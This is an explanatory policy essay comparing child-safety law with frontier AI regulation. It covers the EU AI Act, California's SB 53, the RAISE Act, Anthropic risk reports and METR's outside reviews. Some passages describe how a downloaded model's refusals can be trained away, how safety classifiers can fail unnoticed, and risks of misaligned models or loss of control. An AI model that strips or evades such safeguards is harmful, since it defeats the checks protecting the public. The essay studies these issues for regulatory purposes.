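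## Where does the comparison with frontier AI risk break down?

Many lawmakers who worry about frontier models fear disasters that have not happened yet, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. A lawsuit would be little use after either. The laws they have written rely instead on assessments, codes, incident reports and outside checks. Child safety law also uses these tools, but for rather different risks.

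### What frontier law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a large-scale risk from the abilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

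A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply, much as they are under the UK's safe harbour. The code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last mainly means manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so one child's dependence on a chatbot, the kind of harm that concerns the chatbot laws, would not obviously count.

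California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law focuses on single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum level of risk. In effect it holds companies to their own promises, as the Children's Code does with published policies, so a company can limit its legal exposure by promising less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

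New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and made the act similar to California's.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. The EU's first platform auditors had a similar problem with vague duties and often used the companies'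 own definitions.

| | Assessment | Official code | Incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | Yes, voluntary | Required | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | Required, by the company's own framework | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No audit required |
| RAISE Act | Required, by the company's own framework | No | Within 72 hours | A new state office, but no audit required |
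| White House Accord | Internal controls, with standards to follow | Not yet | Not among the steps announced in December | Auditors, hired by the companies |

None of the four contains anything like a protective default for users or gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue. The two state laws also lack a general safety duty like Britain's, which lets a regulator find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company kept all its promises.

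### Rare harm to other people

Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed was disappointing, but Ofcom could at least measure that exposure. A law against AI catastrophes may give regulators nothing to measure for decades.

If a catastrophe would happen once every 20 years on average without a law, and the law halved that rate, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% without the law and 78% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked, and a single catastrophe would be weak evidence that it had failed. Regulators have to measure something more common, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in tests or how many near misses companies report. Incident reports matter more for frontier AI than for child safety, where surveys can often find victims directly.

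The victims are also different. A child who has a bad experience with a chatbot may complain, and her parents may cancel the subscription. Someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to complain, and the people he attacks were never customers. The victims could sue, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an attack caused $500 billion in damage and the company behind the model was worth $100 billion, at least $400 billion would go unpaid. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore deter the company too little for the size of the harm, which is a strong argument for duties that apply before any harm occurs.

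However, child safety law also deals with some harm to people who don't use the product. Jiao and colleagues point out that the harmed child is often not the person who accepted the terms or set up the system. The girls in Almendralejo had never used the app that made fake nude pictures of them, so no age check or parental control on their own phones could have helped. The researchers recommend controls on what the system will generate, including a check that the person in a picture has consented. A duty not to produce certain material, whoever asks for it, would also suit weapons risks. The parts of child safety law that depend on protecting the user from the product carry over least well.

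### Risks before release

A frontier model can be dangerous while only the company's employees are using it, whereas a social network can't hurt a child until people join it. Someone might steal the model, it might damage the company's systems, or it might help build a more capable successor that nobody yet knows how to control.

Most child safety duties start at or shortly before launch. Even the assessments that companies must write in advance assume that the public will soon use the product, but the public may never use a given frontier model.

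A regulator that tests only the products on sale can also get a misleading picture of what a company has. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving. Anyone who looked only at the released models, as such a regulator would, could explain the recent gains as a single jump. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9.

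The AI Act partly covers risks that arise before a model reaches the market. Palumbo notes in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026) that providers must address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that the duties didn't apply.

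SB 53 is clearer. Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't read these summaries. The state learns from them that there is a risk to ask about, but the law gives it no power to stop a company from using the model.

### Models with no single operator

Child safety law can still apply when companies publish their models for anyone to download. A firm that builds a companion app on a downloaded model is the operator, and it has the same duties to its users as an operator that rents a model from OpenAI.

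A model's refusals are a product of its training, and a moderately skilled user who downloads the model and runs it themselves can train them away. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it has no duties as a provider, and the original provider cannot restore them.

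It would make sense to judge an open model before release by what it can do without its safeguards, since someone will probably remove them. That is a stricter test than a company running its own chatbot would need to pass. It could also prevent the release of models with uses that child safety advocates should like. For instance, a school can run an open model on its own computers without sending pupils' conversations to a technology company.

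### Abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal

A chatbot company can look for signs of a child's distress in what she types. The company may miss them, but they are there in the conversation. A model's ability to help make a pathogen may never appear in ordinary conversations, because hardly anyone asks for that help and the model refuses those who do.

Testers have to draw out a frontier model's dangerous abilities. They may use a version that doesn't refuse, give it scientific software, and ask specialists whether its instructions would work. They can also compare how well novices do a task with and without the model. If the model does badly, the testers still don't know whether it lacks the ability or they used the wrong method. The paediatricians who posed as teenagers in crisis had a smaller problem, because a tester who finds no failures in 300 realistic conversations can at least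 calculate an upper limit on how often the chatbot fails. Testers can't calculate a similar limit for an ability that nobody has managed to draw out.

Tests also stop being informative when models become too good at them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's account of the company's latest risk report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk as low but, in the writer's view, with noticeably less conviction.

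Tests for frontier AI risk may also need more secrecy. A regulator could publish most of its tests for emotional dependence, and the main danger would be that companies trained their models to pass them. But publishing a detailed test of a model's knowledge of pathogens might help someone make a pathogen. Outside checks for frontier AI risk will therefore probably have to depend on a few people whom both the company and the government trust.

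### Just under a factor of two

Those people have already found a problem familiar from the platforms' self-assessments. It concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

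In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

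METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both versions. It calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

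Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the difference matters only because the policy turns it into a yes or a no. Under Ofcom's rule that companies should choose the higher risk level when the evidence is inconclusive, Anthropic would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed in August. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

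METR published a broader study on the same day as its review. From August to October, it saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, but it didn't try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

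Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

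Anthropic has a better reason to withhold evidence than any social network could give, because nobody could use good evidence about X's moderation to build something dangerous. But that reason justifies withholding the evidence from the public, not from a regulator who reads it in confidence. The Digital Services Act already makes this distinction. A large platform may remove confidential material from the public version of its audit report, but must send regulators the complete version and explain what it removed. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should likewise ask to see METR's full report.

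Anthropic also compares well with the platforms in that it had a threshold and a number, so METR could show that the public wording was too reassuring. ECNL could not do the same with X's three tiers of risk, because X had given no thresholds. The August report made other awkward disclosures, including that the company had raised its rating for the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for alarming information that the company did not have to reveal, but noted that readers must presume it hadn't left out the worst.

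This openness depends on the company. Anthropic had the right to veto an earlier METR review of the report's section on misalignment, or to remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that the evaluators made only minor changes after its comments. For the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Outside review has also led to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

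A company that never gives METR access will not face headlines about redactions. If the only scrutiny is voluntary, the most open companies will look the worst, and others will learn to be less open. Mandatory access would remove that penalty for openness. It would also let the public see whether Anthropic's wording in August was unusual, which they cannot judge from one company.

### Vetting the user

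Frontier AI has a counterpart to age checks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model that Anthropic released under two names in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Vetting professionals before giving them fuller access resembles protecting everyone by default and checking only those who want more. A hospital's security team may need to know exactly how an attack on its network would work, and a filter that can't tell the team from an attacker will either refuse the team or help the attacker. Vetting leaves fewer of these cases to the filter. It also applies to professionals at work, who are used to showing credentials, so it intrudes less than scanning the face of every user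 with an ordinary request.

Limiting the less restricted version of a model to approved organisations could reduce misuse even if the vetting were quite poor. Suppose one person in 50,000 would misuse that version. If 500 million people had access, about 10,000 of them would misuse it. If the company approved only 2,000 organisations with 50 users each, and its vetting did no better than chance at detecting bad intentions, about two people would.

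An age check has mostly succeeded if only 2% of the children who try it get through, but a check on access to dangerous knowledge may fail completely if it lets through one capable person. Intent is also harder to verify than age, because a passport shows how old someone is but no document shows what a biologist intends to do. The AI company vets the employer, and the person at the keyboard might be a disgruntled employee or a hacker with a stolen password. Vetted users therefore need monitoring after approval, whereas an adult who has proved her age can usually be left alone.

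Fable, the version for everyone else, also has to remain secure. It is the same underlying model as Mythos, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards may gain much of what the vetting was supposed to control. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that detects dangerous requests, and Anthropic retrospectively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

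The company largely sets its own rules for access. Ofcom says which kinds of age check count as highly effective, but neither the AI Act nor the two state laws specifies who should get a model like Mythos or how a rejected applicant can appeal. A large American hospital will probably find it easier to qualify than a freelance security researcher in Nairobi, who may be just as trustworthy. Vetting only delays wider access to these capabilities if another company later publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download.

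### Two meanings of systemic risk

The EU uses the phrase "systemic risk" for both platforms and AI models. Hacker and colleagues argue that the older law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. It lists a broad range of harms and applies to any platform with more than 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population.

Some critics object to the AI Act's focus on risks "specific" to the most advanced models. On the reading they find most convincing, a risk counts only if those models make it significantly worse than older ones do. A severe and widespread harm could therefore fail to qualify because a five-year-old model causes it just as well. Their examples include apps that make fake nude pictures, which often run on fairly modest image models. A model could also lose its status as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even if the same people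 were still using it in the same way.

Their other main objection is to the requirement that a risk have a significant impact on the "Union market", which is a poor fit for discrimination or damage to democracy. Palumbo thinks this matters less than it seems. Both acts rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and the AI Act also mentions harm to "society as a whole", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything.

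One reply is that the two acts have different targets. The Digital Services Act addresses the platforms that organise public discussion, while the AI Act regulates the technology that produces content, according to CMPF, a media freedom research centre in Florence. A platform becomes dangerous mainly by reaching many people, whereas a model can be dangerous because of what it can do. The AI Act can therefore cover a provider with very few customers, as Palumbo notes. It would be reckless to wait until a model that could help design a pathogen had 45 million users before regulating it.

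That seems right for weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fake nudes. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may have good practical reasons to put the heaviest duties on a few models, such as sparing small companies. They want the act to say so openly, without implying that other models pose no systemic risk.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply when a platform builds in its own model, as X did with Grok. Under the AI Act's preamble, a very large platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the matching AI duties, unless significant risks emerge that the older law doesn't cover. This spares the company a second assessment of the same thing. Hacker and colleagues warn that it works only if the remaining assessment considers the model and the platform together, since Grok's images did far more damage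 on a network that could spread them to millions.

Other products may escape the systemic risk duties of both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes a blind spot in the AI Act, which recognises systemic risk in models although the harm often occurs in the systems built on them. For example, a companion app with five million European users could run on a small, cheap model. The model would not be advanced enough for the AI Act's systemic risk duties, the app would be far too small for the Digital Services Act's, and companionship is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The app would still have to make clear that it is an AI, and the AI Act bans systems that exploit a child's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. But the provider would not have to assess whether children were becoming dependent on the app.
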